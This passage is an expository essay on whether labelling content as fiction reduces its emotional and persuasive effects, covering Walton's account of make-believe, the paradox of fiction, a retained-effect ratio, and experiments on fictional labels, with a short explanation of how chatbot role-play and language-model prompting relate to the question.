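# Does framing an interaction as fiction change its real psychological and behavioural effects?

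## What a fictional frame is and how to measure what it changes

A fictional frame is a signal, accepted by whoever receives it, that some content is an invention, a game or a performance. A novel's cover carries one, as does the opening line of a role-play. Content has a real frame when someone presents it as true or as actually happening. Parents rely on this difference when they tell a frightened child that it is only a film. Companies that sell chatbots as characters give their customers a similar assurance. Voinea, Register and colleagues report in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) that Character.AI placed a notice in the box where users type, warning that "everything Characters say is made up".

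How far that assurance holds is an empirical matter, and it involves two separate questions that are often confused. The first is whether fiction affects people at all, and it clearly does, since people cry at films. The second is whether calling something fiction makes its effects smaller than they would otherwise have been, and by how much.

Suppose a woman alone at home reads the words "I'm outside your house and I can see you." If a friend who has been behaving strangely texted them, she checks the locks and perhaps calls the police. If they are in a thriller, she keeps reading. If a chatbot writes them while playing a stalker in a story she started, she also knows that nobody is outside, but the line is addressed to her, responds to what she just typed, and may include her street name because she supplied it. Her pulse may rise in all three cases. Knowing that the threat is unreal in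 the thriller and the role-play doesn't guarantee that her pulse rises less or that she sleeps better than after the text, so researchers have to measure both.

### Four kinds of frame

The simplest frame is a label that tells the audience whether the events in a finished text or film really happened. Labels suit experiments because a researcher can change the label and keep the content the same.

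In a game with rules, people really do bluff, shoot at figures on a screen or take each other's money, but the rules determine what those acts count as, so a lie in poker is a legal move. The frame is then an agreement about conduct as much as a claim about what is true.

A person who plays a role takes the part of a character, like an actor or a trainee playing an angry customer. She speaks the character's words in her own voice and has to work out for herself how the character would react next.

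A person who writes a story with a chatbot experiences it while it is still being written. She gives the chatbot a role, it replies in that role, and what happens next depends on both of them. She may also play a character, and the company may have labelled the conversation as fiction.

These frames overlap (a tabletop role-playing game has both rules and roles), but they need separate names because evidence about one may not apply to another. For example, an experiment in which students read a story labelled "invented" provides little evidence about how speaking as a torturer for two hours affects someone.

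### Walton's account of make-believe

The philosopher Kendall Walton traced novels, plays and pictures back to children's games of make-believe, in which players act and imagine as if something were so while knowing that it is not. Make-believe needs props, which Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, defines as real objects or states of affairs that make propositions "fictional", meaning true in the make-believe world. In an example from Semeijn (2023), two players pretend that tree stumps are bears. The stumps are props, and the rule "a stump counts as a bear" is what Walton calls a principle of generation. Together they produce fictional truths, which the players are supposed to imagine. Five stumps in the garden make it fictionally true that there are five bears, whether or not the players have counted them. On this account, the printed words of a novel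 are also props, and they prescribe what a reader is to imagine.

Walton (1992), in *Make-Believe and Its Role in Pictorial Representation and the Acquisition of Knowledge*, applies the account to feelings. He describes a painting of children playing on a broken-down stagecoach, and calls the driver Rodney. Rodney really is tense and excited, and he really feels his chest swell. He imagines the swelling to be pride at bringing the passengers through safely, but he is not really proud, because he knows that there is no journey. Spectators at *Romeo and Juliet* likewise shed actual tears and imagine them to be tears of grief, though they know there is nobody to grieve for. Walton compares this to a sleeper who hears a real alarm clock and dreams that it is the school bell. Walton calls the felt, bodily state a quasi-emotion. The state is real and can be strong, but it lacks the belief that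 would make it fear or grief in the full sense.

Walton's account suggests that a fictional frame might leave sensations largely intact while preventing much of what they would normally lead to, such as running away or calling for help. But he argues from examples, which cannot show how much, if at all, knowing that a film is fiction lowers a frightened viewer's heart rate.

Walton does give a reason to expect that roles differ from labels. He once pasted a photograph of himself and his son in a canoe onto a painted seascape, and was disappointed with the result. He could imagine *that* he was paddling through heavy seas, but he imagined watching himself paddle, whereas a child on a hobby horse imagines riding. He also asks his audience to think of two films of the same roller-coaster ride, both shot from the last car. In one the camera stays level with the horizon, and in the other it tilts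 with the car. Both films contain the same information, yet the viewer of the tilting film has the impression of riding and is more likely to feel sick. If he is right, a fiction's effect on the body can depend on the position the frame gives a person inside it, even when the content and the knowledge that it is a film are the same.

Chatbot text is a different kind of prop from a novel. Dostoevsky decided that Prince Myshkin, the hero of *The Idiot*, has epilepsy, and no reader can change that. Voinea and colleagues describe a chatbot's text as a responsive prop: the user tells the chatbot what to imagine and then imagines what its reply prescribes, so they generate the fictional truths together. Users also bring in facts from their own lives. The woman's street in the stalker story is real, so a sentence that mentions it is partly true outside the game.

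### The paradox of fiction

Rodney's swelling chest belongs to an older puzzle, which Radford and Weston, in *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975), brought into modern philosophy. Philosophers now usually state it as three claims, a wording that came after Radford's paper. Each sounds right, and they cannot all be true:

1. People have genuine emotions about fictional characters.
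2. They do not believe that those characters exist.
3. Nobody can have a genuine emotion about something without believing that it exists.

Walton rejects the first claim and denies that viewers of a horror film feel real fear. The obvious objection is that a viewer who screams and sweats is not pretending to do so. Walton's defenders can accept that these reactions are real and still deny that they amount to fear. If a relative announces a death and then admits it was a trick, the victim's hollow feeling may linger for an hour, but few people would say she is still grieving for someone she knows is alive.

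Many philosophers reject the third claim instead. Some think a person can fear a demon just by thinking of it vividly, without believing in demons. Others hold that emotions are fundamentally feelings or bodily changes, which can start before any judgement about what exists. Phobias support rejecting the claim, since a man can be terrified of a dog he knows is gentle. But the parallel with fiction is imperfect, because he also crosses the street to avoid the dog, whereas cinema audiences stay in their seats.

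Few deny the second claim, that audiences don't believe the fiction is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* points out that people who believed in the zombies on the screen would behave very differently from an audience. Coleridge's "suspension of disbelief" suggests that audiences do believe, but a narrower version of that idea is easier to defend: the visual system may register a real face while the viewer knows there is none.

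Radford himself accepted the conflict. He thought that being moved by Anna Karenina is natural but incoherent, like shouting advice at a football team on television.

These positions conflict less than they seem to if emotion is a sequence of events. In *An emotion regulation account of the paradox of fiction*, Koroma divides emotion into a situation, an appraisal of that situation and a response, and matches each proposed solution to the paradox to one of these stages. He also points out that someone who discovers that the snake on the path is a stick calms down, while a reader of *Anna Karenina* weeps despite knowing from the first page that Anna doesn't exist. So knowing that something is unreal dampens emotion only partly, at best, and may affect some stages more than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stacie Friend goes further, arguing that bodily reaction,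 felt quality, motivation and evaluation all come in degrees, and that none of them cleanly separates "fictional" from "ordinary" emotions. If she is right, it is more useful to ask how much a fictional frame changes each kind of effect. Researchers can measure how much people cry, for example, though this won't settle whether the tears should be called grief.

### The retained effect

Measuring what a frame changes takes three groups of people. One meets the content under the real frame, one meets the same content under the fictional frame, and a control group does not meet it at all. The retained effect is the share of the real frame's effect that is still there under the fictional frame:

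**retained effect = (fiction − control) / (real − control)**

In an invented example, distress is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The control group averages 2, the group that took the threatening message for real averages 7, and the group that read it as fiction averages 5. The fictional message raised distress by 3 points and the real one by 5, so the retained effect is 3/5, or 0.6, and the frame removed the other two fifths. Dividing the raw scores would give 5/7, about 0.71, which is too high because it includes the 2 points of distress that people had anyway.

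With the control group at 2 and the real-frame group at 7, other results would read as follows.

| Average under the fictional frame | Retained effect | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | The frame removed the whole effect |
| 5 | 0.6 | The frame removed 40% of it |
| 7 | 1 | The frame made no difference |
| 8 | 1.2 | The content had more effect as fiction than as fact |
| 1 | −0.2 | The fiction moved people in the opposite direction |

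Each outcome has its own ratio. A story presented as fiction might keep nearly all of its effect on heart rate but almost none of its effect on whether people lock the door. The frame's influence can also depend on when the outcome is measured. Effects that last after the story, game or role-play has ended are called carry-over, and a frame that changes little during a film could still shorten the distress people feel that night.

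Drug researchers use the same fraction. When a new medicine is safer or easier to take than the standard one, they ask how much of the standard drug's advantage over a placebo it keeps. Hsieh and Lu (2020), in *The generalized inference on the ratio of mean differences*, write this as the new drug's effect minus the placebo's, divided by the standard drug's effect minus the placebo's. By convention a new treatment has to preserve more than half of that advantage, according to *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials*, though some argue for a stricter threshold. Doctors often cannot ethically give a placebo to seriously ill patients, so researchers take the denominator from older trials and assume that the standard drug still works as well as it did then. Researchers who study fiction may be tempted to do the same, because it is hard to justify convincing volunteers that someone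 is really outside their house. A ratio that takes its real-frame effect from an earlier study depends on the assumption that the new volunteers would have reacted like the earlier ones.

The ratio is also unreliable when the real effect is small. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that dividing by a noisy number close to zero can produce almost any value. In another invented example, a mild message leaves the control group at 2.0, the real-frame group at 2.4 and the fiction group at 2.3, so the retained effect is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If chance had put the real-frame group at 2.2, the retained effect would have been 1.5, and at 2.6 it would have been 0.5. In the first example, the same shift of 0.2 in either direction would have kept the result between about 0.58 and 0.63.

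Fieller's method, the standard way to compute a confidence interval for a ratio, tests every candidate value *r*. If *r* is the true ratio, then (fiction − control) − *r* × (real − control) should be zero apart from sampling error, and the interval contains every *r* that passes this test. If each group's average has a standard error of 0.3, about what 44 people per group would give if individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the strongly distressing message's retained effect is 0.46 to 0.75. For the mild message, the test rejects no value, so the data are compatible with complete protection, with none, and with fiction making matters much worse. Franz stresses that this is not a flaw of the method. The interval is finite only if the real effect differs significantly from zero, and any procedure that always returns a finite interval can fall short of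 its stated confidence by an arbitrary amount. Pooling many such ratios may not help, since in the worst case their average is no more informative than a single one. It is safer to look at the two differences first and to divide only when the real effect clearly differs from zero.

Many studies of fiction have no real-frame group. They compare people who saw a film or played a game with people who did not. In the distress example, such a study would find a score of 5 with the fiction and 2 without it, and conclude correctly that the fiction upset people, but it could not show whether the fictional frame protected them. The retained effect would be a third if the real version had produced a score of 11 on some longer scale, but 1 if it had produced a score of 5. Voinea and colleagues recall the reports of more suicides among young men after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in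 1774. Even taken at face value, those reports don't show whether a true account of the same death would have done more harm or less.

A study also needs a control group to show where people start, because the retained effect depends on it. Scores of 5 for fiction and 7 for fact give a retained effect of 0.6 if people start from 2, but 0 if they start from 5, because the fiction then had no effect.

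A study with all three groups can still be misreported. Suppose it has only 15 people per group and individual scores have a standard deviation of 3. The difference between the same averages of 5 and 7 then has a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a careless author reports that the frame made no difference. The best estimate is still that it removed 40% of the effect. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) coded 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as the absence of an effect. They counted soft wording such as "the groups were similar", so a more lenient reader would arrive at a lower but still worrying figure.

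Showing that two frames have practically the same effect requires a test designed for that purpose. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes a test in which the researcher first sets the largest difference that would not matter, such as 3 heartbeats per minute in either direction. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out both a difference above +3 and one below −3. In the paper's example, two small groups whose heart rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.28) failed this test, so the result was inconclusive. With many more measurements, a non-significant difference did pass. In fiction research, the hard part is choosing the margin, because researchers must decide how much extra distress is too little to matter, preferably before seeing the data.

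### Language models, personas, prompting and training

The same three-way comparison works for the software that plays the stalker. This software is a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment is. It writes a reply by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, billions of numbers that govern the calculation. In the first and largest round of training, the model predicts how passages from books, websites and other writing continue, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the actual continuation more probable. Later rounds reward helpful answers and make the model follow instructions.

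A model's training text contains a vast number of speakers, so it can write in almost anyone's voice. Its persona is the character whose voice and dispositions it produces at a given moment. The courteous assistant that most users meet is a persona that the developer's training has made the default. With one sentence, a user can get the model to produce a different persona, such as a stalker in a thriller.

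That sentence is a prompt. Prompting changes the current conversation because the model calculates each reply from all the text it is given, but it does not change the model's weights, so the stalker does not carry over to a new conversation. Some products save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, but that is still prompting. Training changes the weights, so it can affect every later conversation, including those with people who have never heard of the story. Developers often train a finished model further on a chosen set of texts, which they call fine-tuning.

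A fictional frame can reach a model through a prompt or through its training data. In a prompt, the frame is a statement next to the content, such as "this is a scene from a novel". A researcher can replace it with a statement that the events are real, or remove the content, and compare what the model does. In training, the frame is a label inside the texts, and the model may learn the content with or without the label. Unlike training, a prompted role-play doesn't change the model's weights, but its text stays in the model's context until the conversation ends, so it can still influence replies after the user has said the game is over.

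## Emotional reactions to events labelled fictional

Researchers can test whether a fictional label changes emotional reactions by showing two people the same photograph of a wounded man and telling only one of them that the wound is makeup. For *The distinctive role of executive functions in implicit emotion regulation*, Sperduti, Makowski and colleagues (2017) wrote two captions for each picture, such as "Body of an injured man" and "Injury makeup on a man".

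Psychologists call the response to the makeup caption fictional reappraisal. Reappraisal means changing a feeling by reinterpreting what caused it, as when a man watching his wife's painful treatment thinks of it as the start of her recovery. In fictional reappraisal, the new interpretation is that the event is staged or invented. The experimenters supply the caption, with no instruction to calm down, and check whether the reaction weakens.

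### From the caption to the reaction

In that experiment, the caption stayed on the screen for five seconds, and after a pause of seven to ten seconds the picture appeared for six. Viewers had to remember the caption during the pause and then apply it to what looked like a real injury. Remembering it may be the hard part. Among the 34 participants, those who were better at updating their working memory (replacing old items with new ones in a running sequence) reported a larger drop in feeling for the most intense pictures. This is weak evidence, because updating ability accounted for only 12% of the variation between people, and scores on three other mental tests did not predict the drop.

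Researchers then record the reaction using several measures, which don't always agree. Ratings capture what people notice about their own feelings, usually how intense and unpleasant they are. A participant who has just read the caption "makeup" may feel that a low rating is expected. Sperduti and colleagues collected their ratings later in the session, during a second showing without captions, which makes this less likely.

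Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, and electrodes on two fingers detect the change within a few seconds. It measures how aroused someone is, but not whether they feel delight or horror. The heart tends to slow briefly when someone attends to a picture, and slows more if the picture is unpleasant. Greater slowing can therefore reflect closer attention as well as stronger feeling.

The late positive potential is a wave in the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers can measure it less than a second after a picture appears. In *Deconstructing Reappraisal*, Foti and Hajcak write that the wave is larger after emotional pictures than after neutral ones. They caution that a smaller wave after reappraisal might reflect the mental effort of reinterpreting the picture instead of weaker emotion.

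### All four measures in one experiment

Makowski, Sperduti and colleagues (2019), in *Phenomenal, bodily and brain correlates of fictional reappraisal*, recorded the subjective, bodily and brain responses of 33 young adults to pictures labelled as real or simulated. They told participants that the European Film Academy had supplied the pictures, half from documentaries or amateur photographers and half from film sets. In fact, every picture came from a standard research collection of realistic photographs, and a computer assigned the labels at random. They also warned participants that a few labels would be wrong. Each person saw 96 pictures, half neutral and half showing things like war, car crashes and surgery. The word REAL or SIMULATION appeared for three seconds before each one. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings and said whether they believed the label.

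Participants often didn't believe the labels. They took about 57% of the unpleasant pictures labelled "simulation" to be staged, compared with about 30% of those labelled "real". Makowski and colleagues analysed each measure both by label and by what participants believed, and reported whichever analysis fitted the data better.

Their results allow a rough estimate of the retained effect if neutral pictures in the "real" category serve as the control group. All figures are in standard deviations except heart rate, which is in beats per minute.

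| Measure | Sorted by | Effect of unpleasant pictures when real | Change when simulated | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported intensity | Belief | 1.05 | −0.25 | 0.76 |
| Reported unpleasantness | Belief | 1.61 | −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Skin conductance | Label | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Late positive potential | Label | 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| Slowing of the heart | Belief | 0.68 | +0.56 | 1.82 |

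This table does not show that a fictional frame reduces brain and skin responses more than it reduces conscious feeling. The pictures had little effect on skin conductance or the late positive potential even without the fictional frame, so those ratios have small denominators. The 95% interval for the drop in skin conductance runs from 0.007 to 0.19. Even with the denominator held fixed, the share of the effect retained could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.97. For reported intensity, the same calculation using the full range of the estimate gives 0.62 to 0.88.

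Another problem with the rows sorted by belief is that the computer randomly assigned only the labels, not the beliefs. A person who feels little at the sight of a crash may conclude that it must be staged, in which case the weak feeling caused the belief. Sorting by label avoids this problem, but it probably understates the effect of a fully accepted frame, since the label changed people's minds about only about a quarter of the pictures.

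The researchers had not expected simulation to strengthen the heart-rate reaction. They suggest that the heart slowed more because judging a doubtful label took attention, or that a marked slowing itself inclined people to judge a picture as staged. Belief also fitted the heart-rate data only slightly better than the label did. This row is weak evidence that fiction upsets people more.

### Earlier recordings from the brain and skin

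Mocaiber and colleagues had already found a smaller late positive potential, an EEG measure, under a fictional label. According to Sperduti and colleagues, the group showed photographs of mutilated bodies in 2010 and introduced them either as film scenes or as real. In a brain-scanning experiment published the following year, the amygdala and insula, two regions involved in processing emotion, were active under the real label but not under the fictional one, while prefrontal activity accompanied the fictional label. The EEG result is easier to interpret, because an activation that passes a statistical threshold in one condition but not in the other does not by itself show that the two conditions differ. Mocaiber's group also found that the fictional label narrowed the difference in heart slowing between unpleasant and neutral pictures, the reverse of what Makowski and colleagues saw.

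Skin conductance has been the measure least affected by fictional labels. In *The paradox of fiction* (2016), Sperduti, Arcangeli and colleagues showed 29 people silent clips of about four and a half seconds, described either as real footage or as scenes from mock documentaries. Participants rated unpleasant clips as less intense under the fictional label (5.02 against 5.48 on a scale from 0 to 7), but their skin conductance did not differ significantly. In the 2017 picture experiment, the fictional label also lowered ratings but not skin conductance.

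Those two results are weaker evidence of no effect than they look. The most intense pictures in the 2017 experiment raised skin conductance by 0.17, and the fictional caption changed it by −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.04. The caption could therefore have removed nearly two thirds of the bodily response or increased it. Makowski and colleagues note that both earlier experiments showed a slight downward trend, and they attribute their own positive result partly to showing more pictures and processing the signal better.

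Timing may also matter. In a 1964 experiment, Lazarus and Alfert reduced viewers' skin conductance during a distressing film, and an introduction beforehand worked better than a commentary during the film. Sperduti and colleagues suspect that their own captions and pictures followed each other too quickly for the body to adjust. They also suggest that a fictional frame mainly changes what people feel consciously and does not affect arousal, which would fit Walton's view that Rodney's chest really swells. On present evidence, a small drop in skin conductance is more likely than none, but that evidence comes largely from one experiment.

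### Sad films and stories

Labelling scenes that have a plot as fact or fiction has sometimes made no detectable difference to viewers' emotions. In an experiment on sadness published by the psychologist Thalia Goldstein in 2009, 59 young adults watched film clips, including one from *Love Story* that half of them believed to be fact and half fiction (Lavers, 2009, *Fact or fiction, sad movies have same effects*). Each person saw two clips introduced as factual and two as fictional, and also recalled a sad event from their own life (Futility Closet, 2019, *Safe Tears*). Sadness and anxiety did not differ between the two labels, according to a summary by Relkov (2013, *Research Bulletin*). People's own memories made them about as sad as the films did, but more anxious.

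Goldstein concluded that people don't mind intense sadness if it comes without anxiety, which might explain why they pay to see tragedies. This is plausible, but the fictional label doesn't explain the lack of anxiety, because the clips described as factual caused no more anxiety than those described as fictional. A film about strangers differs from the viewer's own bereavement in many other ways, which might explain it instead.

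Her clips also came from well-known feature films. Sperduti and colleagues object that a viewer who believes *Love Story* is based on real events still knows that she is watching actors. The experiment therefore tested the effect of believing that a story really happened, but provided little evidence about the effect of knowing that the emotion on screen is acted. LaMarre and Landreville found that people felt guiltier, though no more disgusted, after a documentary about the Rwandan genocide than after a feature film about it, but the two films differed in more than their framing.

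A written story avoids the problem of actors. Ebert and Meyvis (2020), in *Psychological distance in hedonic prediction and consumption*, gave 52 students an account of a girl who dies of meningitis. Some learned beforehand that it came from a newspaper, and others that someone had written it to resemble a newspaper story. Their ratings of sadness, distress and absorption, on a scale from 1 to 9, averaged 5.79 when the story was labelled real and 6.18 when it was labelled fictional. The remaining students read the story without a label and predicted how they would have reacted with one. Their predictions averaged 6.28 for a real story and 3.79 for a fictional one.

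With about 13 people in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction, but it was unlikely to miss the 2.5-point reduction that the students predicted. If the groups were of equal size, the published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.5 for the difference between the labels, so the data are hard to reconcile with a drop of much more than 0.6 points. People seem to overestimate how much knowing that a story is invented will protect them.

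Ebert and Meyvis attribute this to absorption. Readers begin by taking the protagonist's point of view and treating the events as happening now. Correcting for the story being invented takes attention, and absorbed readers have little to spare. The best evidence they offer is an experiment in which people won prizes available either at once or in six weeks. Both groups were equally happy just after winning, but when the researchers asked after a delay, those who had to wait for the prize were less happy. If fiction works the same way, a label will have the least effect while someone is absorbed in the story and more effect afterwards. That could also explain why labels changed ratings of briefly shown pictures, which leave little time for absorption, but nobody has directly compared stories and pictures.

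### Material that touches the viewer's own life

In the clip experiment, participants also rated how strongly each scene reminded them of something in their own past. Sperduti and colleagues conclude that personal memories counteract the fictional label, but the results support only the more limited claim that clips evoking stronger memories felt more intense under both labels, most clearly when the clips were pleasant. Memories would counteract the label only if they raised intensity more under the fictional label than under the real one. The estimate for unpleasant clips is in that direction. The fictional label lowered intensity by 0.40 points for an unpleasant clip with average memories, and this reduction shrank by 0.11 points for each further point on the memory scale, so it would disappear at about three and a half points above average. But the 95% interval for the 0.11 runs from −0.03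 to 0.26, which includes no such effect.

Makowski and colleagues repeated the test and separated two kinds of self-relevance: whether a picture recalled an episode from the person's life, and whether its subject was important to them. Both were associated with stronger feelings, importance much more strongly, but neither changed how much the simulation frame reduced reported intensity. Personal memories shrank the gap in reported unpleasantness between the real and simulation frames, but mainly because pictures taken as real seemed less unpleasant when they recalled something familiar. Importance may have widened the gap in skin conductance, since pictures about subjects people cared about produced a larger response only when labelled real.

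In Goldstein's study, participants who had lived through something like the events in a clip felt worse while watching it, however it was labelled. Self-relevance therefore strengthens the emotional reaction, but it is unsettled whether it also weakens the effect of labelling the clip as fiction.

This matters for a story that someone writes with a chatbot, though what follows is an inference, since none of these experiments involved one. Photographs in research collections show strangers, and *Emotion regulation to idiographic stimuli*, by Speed, Levinson and colleagues, describes reliance on standard material with little personal relevance as a general limitation of studies on controlling emotion. A chatbot story may contain the user's street, her ex-husband's name and the argument they had last week. Suppose the fictional label lowers her distress by half a point on a seven-point scale,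 as it roughly did for the pictures and clips, and the personal details raise it by a full point. A story she knows is invented would then upset her more than a true report about a stranger. The label would still be reducing her distress, because a real message with the same details would upset her even more. If personal memories also weaken the label's effect, the story would upset her more than this estimate suggests.

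### Reactions to whatever comes next

Iosifyan and Wolfe (2024), in *Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions*, asked whether engaging with fiction changes how people react to something else afterwards. In four online studies with 988 participants, everyone first saw six unpleasant images. People in the fiction condition imagined that the images were scenes in a film and wrote down what the main character would feel and do. People in the everyday condition imagined witnessing the scenes and wrote down what they themselves would feel and do. Everyone then saw new unpleasant images or videos that had not been labelled fictional, tried to think about them in a less upsetting way, and rated their feelings from 0 to 100.

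In the first study, the fiction group reacted less strongly to the most intense new images (45 against 51), but not to milder ones. The second study used videos and found a similar difference (55 against 61). In the third and fourth, the differences were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Across all four studies, the pooled average was 51.0 after fiction and 54.7 after the everyday exercise, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations.

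The fiction group was also less bothered by its negative feelings and less keen to reduce them, again by about 0.2 standard deviations when pooled. One explanation is that fiction puts people at a safe distance from bad feelings, so they can tolerate or even enjoy them. Drama therapists aim for something related, which they call aesthetic distance. Iosifyan and Wolfe acknowledge a simpler alternative, that weaker feelings bother people less. Participants did not find the new material easier to reinterpret after fiction, which counts against the idea that the exercise had taught them a skill.

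It isn't clear that fiction was responsible, because the fiction group thought about another person while the everyday group thought about themselves. The last two studies therefore added a group who imagined a real bystander witnessing the scenes. This group's feelings averaged 52.9, against 52.0 for the fiction group in the same studies, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Because no group went straight to the new material, the results also cannot show whether imagining a film calmed people or imagining a real accident unsettled them.

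### Size, duration and the material tested

Where a fictional label has reduced reported feeling, most of the feeling has remained. Measured against a baseline of neutral items labelled real, unpleasant clips in the 2016 experiment kept about 89% of their intensity when labelled fictional. In the 2017 experiment, moderately unpleasant pictures kept about 78% and the most intense ones about 88%. These figures are close to the 76% in Makowski and colleagues' data for pictures that people believed were staged. For the meningitis story, the best estimate is no reduction.

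None of these researchers followed the reaction beyond the laboratory session. The bodily measures cover the few seconds after a picture appears, and participants gave their ratings either immediately or later in the same visit. Iosifyan and Wolfe studied carry-over, but only to the next task.

The material was mostly realistic photographs and very short clips, because it is easier to pass off a real-looking scene as staged than an obvious film still as real. Ordinary fiction uses music, editing and plot to move an audience, but it also constantly reminds people that it is fiction. By contrast, participants in the clip experiment later rated even the unpleasant scenes labelled fictional at only 2.15 on a scale from 0 (real) to 7 (fictional). Everyone in these experiments was a spectator or reader who could not answer back, and nothing in the pictures, films or stories addressed them by name.

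## Beliefs and attitudes taken from stories known to be invented

Readers of *Anna Karenina* know that Anna never lived, but they may still pick up beliefs from the novel about Russian railways, or about what happens to women who leave their husbands. Knowing that a novel is fiction gives readers a reason not to believe that its invented events happened. It gives them little help in judging the novel's claims about the real world, because novelists invent events but usually keep facts such as the location of Paris accurate. It is therefore harder for a fictional frame to block effects on beliefs than effects on feelings. Someone who knows that a wound is makeup no longer has a reason to be distressed by it, but a reader who knows that a murderer is invented can't conclude from this that the author is wrong about real murderers.

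### How a story persuades

The leading explanation is transportation, which means absorption in a story, with attention, imagery and feeling focused on its events. Appel and Richter, in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, describe it as a mental journey during which readers judge claims by the world of the story instead of by what they already know. The theory borrows from the psychology of belief the idea that people at first accept any statement they understand. Rejecting it takes a further step, which absorbed readers seldom take. The idea that people accept statements first is disputed. Richter and colleagues found that people check statements quickly and with little effort when they have the relevant knowledge, although the researchers allow that absorption in a story may stop this checking.

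Absorption should also reduce counter-arguing. Someone who reads an editorial about locking up psychiatric patients knows its author wants to change her mind, so she looks for holes in the argument. When she reads a thriller with the same message, she sees no one trying to persuade her, and stopping to object would spoil the story. She may also identify with a character, seeing events from his position and adopting opinions he voices.

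Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, propose that people distinguish fact from fiction in memory by reasoning about the content, by recalling where they came across it, and through a direct association between the memory and the idea of fiction. Reasoning about the content is enough to rule out a unicorn, but it helps little with a plausible claim about medicine. If readers have also forgotten the source, they may take the claim for ordinary knowledge. The memory itself gives few clues, since people remember a story about as clearly and in as much visual detail whether they read it as fact or as fiction.

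There is less evidence for these mechanisms than the theory's popularity suggests. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled experiments that compared a story with a non-story message, such as a brochure. Stories transported people more, and people who were more transported were slightly more persuaded. But this route accounted for only about 0.01 of the stories' total advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, and it was not detectable in later measurements.

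### Experiments that change only the label

Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, gave 392 students a speech that conflicted with their views. They told some students that the speech had really taken place and others that it was a dramatic creation. To measure how closely students examined the speech, they used one version with strong arguments and one with weak arguments. The more closely people examine a speech, the more the strength of its arguments should affect how convincing they find it.

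Students who enjoy thinking hard examined the speech closely whether it was labelled fact or fiction. The others examined it closely when they took it for fact, but when they took it for fiction they did so only if the researchers had made the topic personally relevant. Yet Green and colleagues found the speech no more persuasive as fact than as fiction. Someone who reads less carefully because a text is labelled fiction is also more likely to accept weak arguments, so the label may protect readers least against those arguments. Because the speech was not a story, absorption in a plot cannot fully explain why the label made so little difference.

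Appel and Maleckar's *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* reports an experiment with all the groups needed to show a retained effect. The 186 participants came from a British online panel. Most read "Murder at the Mall", a story of under a thousand words in which a stranger stabs a child to death in front of her family's friends and turns out to be a psychiatric patient. The control group read an unrelated story by the same author. Everyone then rated five statements about how dangerous psychiatric patients are, on a scale from 1 to 7.

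Readers of the murder story saw one of three introductions. The first presented it as a news magazine article about events in October 2005. The second called it a short story from a literary magazine and added that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The third said the author had passed the story off as true until an investigation exposed it as fake. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate the retained effect, with 95% intervals by Fieller's method.

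| Introduction | Average belief | Rise over control | Retained effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated control story | 3.90 | | | |
| News article | 4.79 | 0.89 | 1 (by definition) | |
| Fictional short story | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 0.74 to 1.98 |
| Exposed fake | 4.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.24 to 1.16 |

This is good evidence that the fiction label did not protect readers much. The best estimate is that it removed none of the effect, though the data are consistent with it removing up to about a quarter. The data do not show that fiction persuades better than news, because the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

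Exposing the story as a lie probably reduced its effect on belief more than labelling it fiction did. The estimated reduction is 37%, but the interval includes no reduction. Readers of the fake were significantly less persuaded than readers of the fiction (p = 0.026), and they were also less absorbed. Absorption accounted statistically for a little over a third of the gap in persuasion, but the researchers measured absorption rather than manipulating it, so something else about the fake label could have caused both differences. The difference between the news and fake versions depended on how much readers enjoyed thinking. Among people who scored one standard deviation above average on this trait, the regression implies that the news version raised the belief by about 0.87 points more than the fake. Among people one standard deviation below average, the labels made no detectable difference.

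Readers understand what "fiction" means for the reliability of a text, but this understanding didn't determine what people came to believe. Appel and Maleckar found that 135 students expected fiction to be less trustworthy and less useful than news, but more trustworthy than a fake. The students also expected to be most absorbed by fiction. Those who overestimated how much a label would soften a sad story likewise understood the distinction.

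In an earlier experiment, in 2000, Green and Brock used the same murder story and also found no difference in its effect between the labels "fact" and "fiction", and no reduction when they introduced it as a dream. Appel and Maleckar report that other teams found similar results with news labels. Several of these results are only failures to find a significant difference, whereas the 2012 experiment also gives an interval that excludes a large protective effect, though for only one story and one set of beliefs. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports that labels naming AI as the author of a political message did not reduce its persuasiveness either, but such labels do not indicate whether the content is invented.

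The result is less strange given how little even the news version should have persuaded anyone. A single true murder is almost no evidence of how dangerous psychiatric patients are in general, so a careful reader would barely change their view after the article and not change it at all after the short story. Readers of both shifted their views by about a full standard deviation. That shift came mainly from something other than the evidence, perhaps the vividness of the scene or the ease with which it later came to mind, and a fictional label takes away only the evidence.

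### False facts planted in stories

Other research uses claims that are plainly right or wrong. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing information about the real world, then tested their general knowledge after a short delay. In the usual version of this experiment, some readers see a sentence in which a character dreams of crossing "the Pacific, the world's largest ocean". Others see the same sentence with the Atlantic instead, or with no ocean named as a baseline. Later, everyone answers "What is the world's largest ocean?" along with many other questions.

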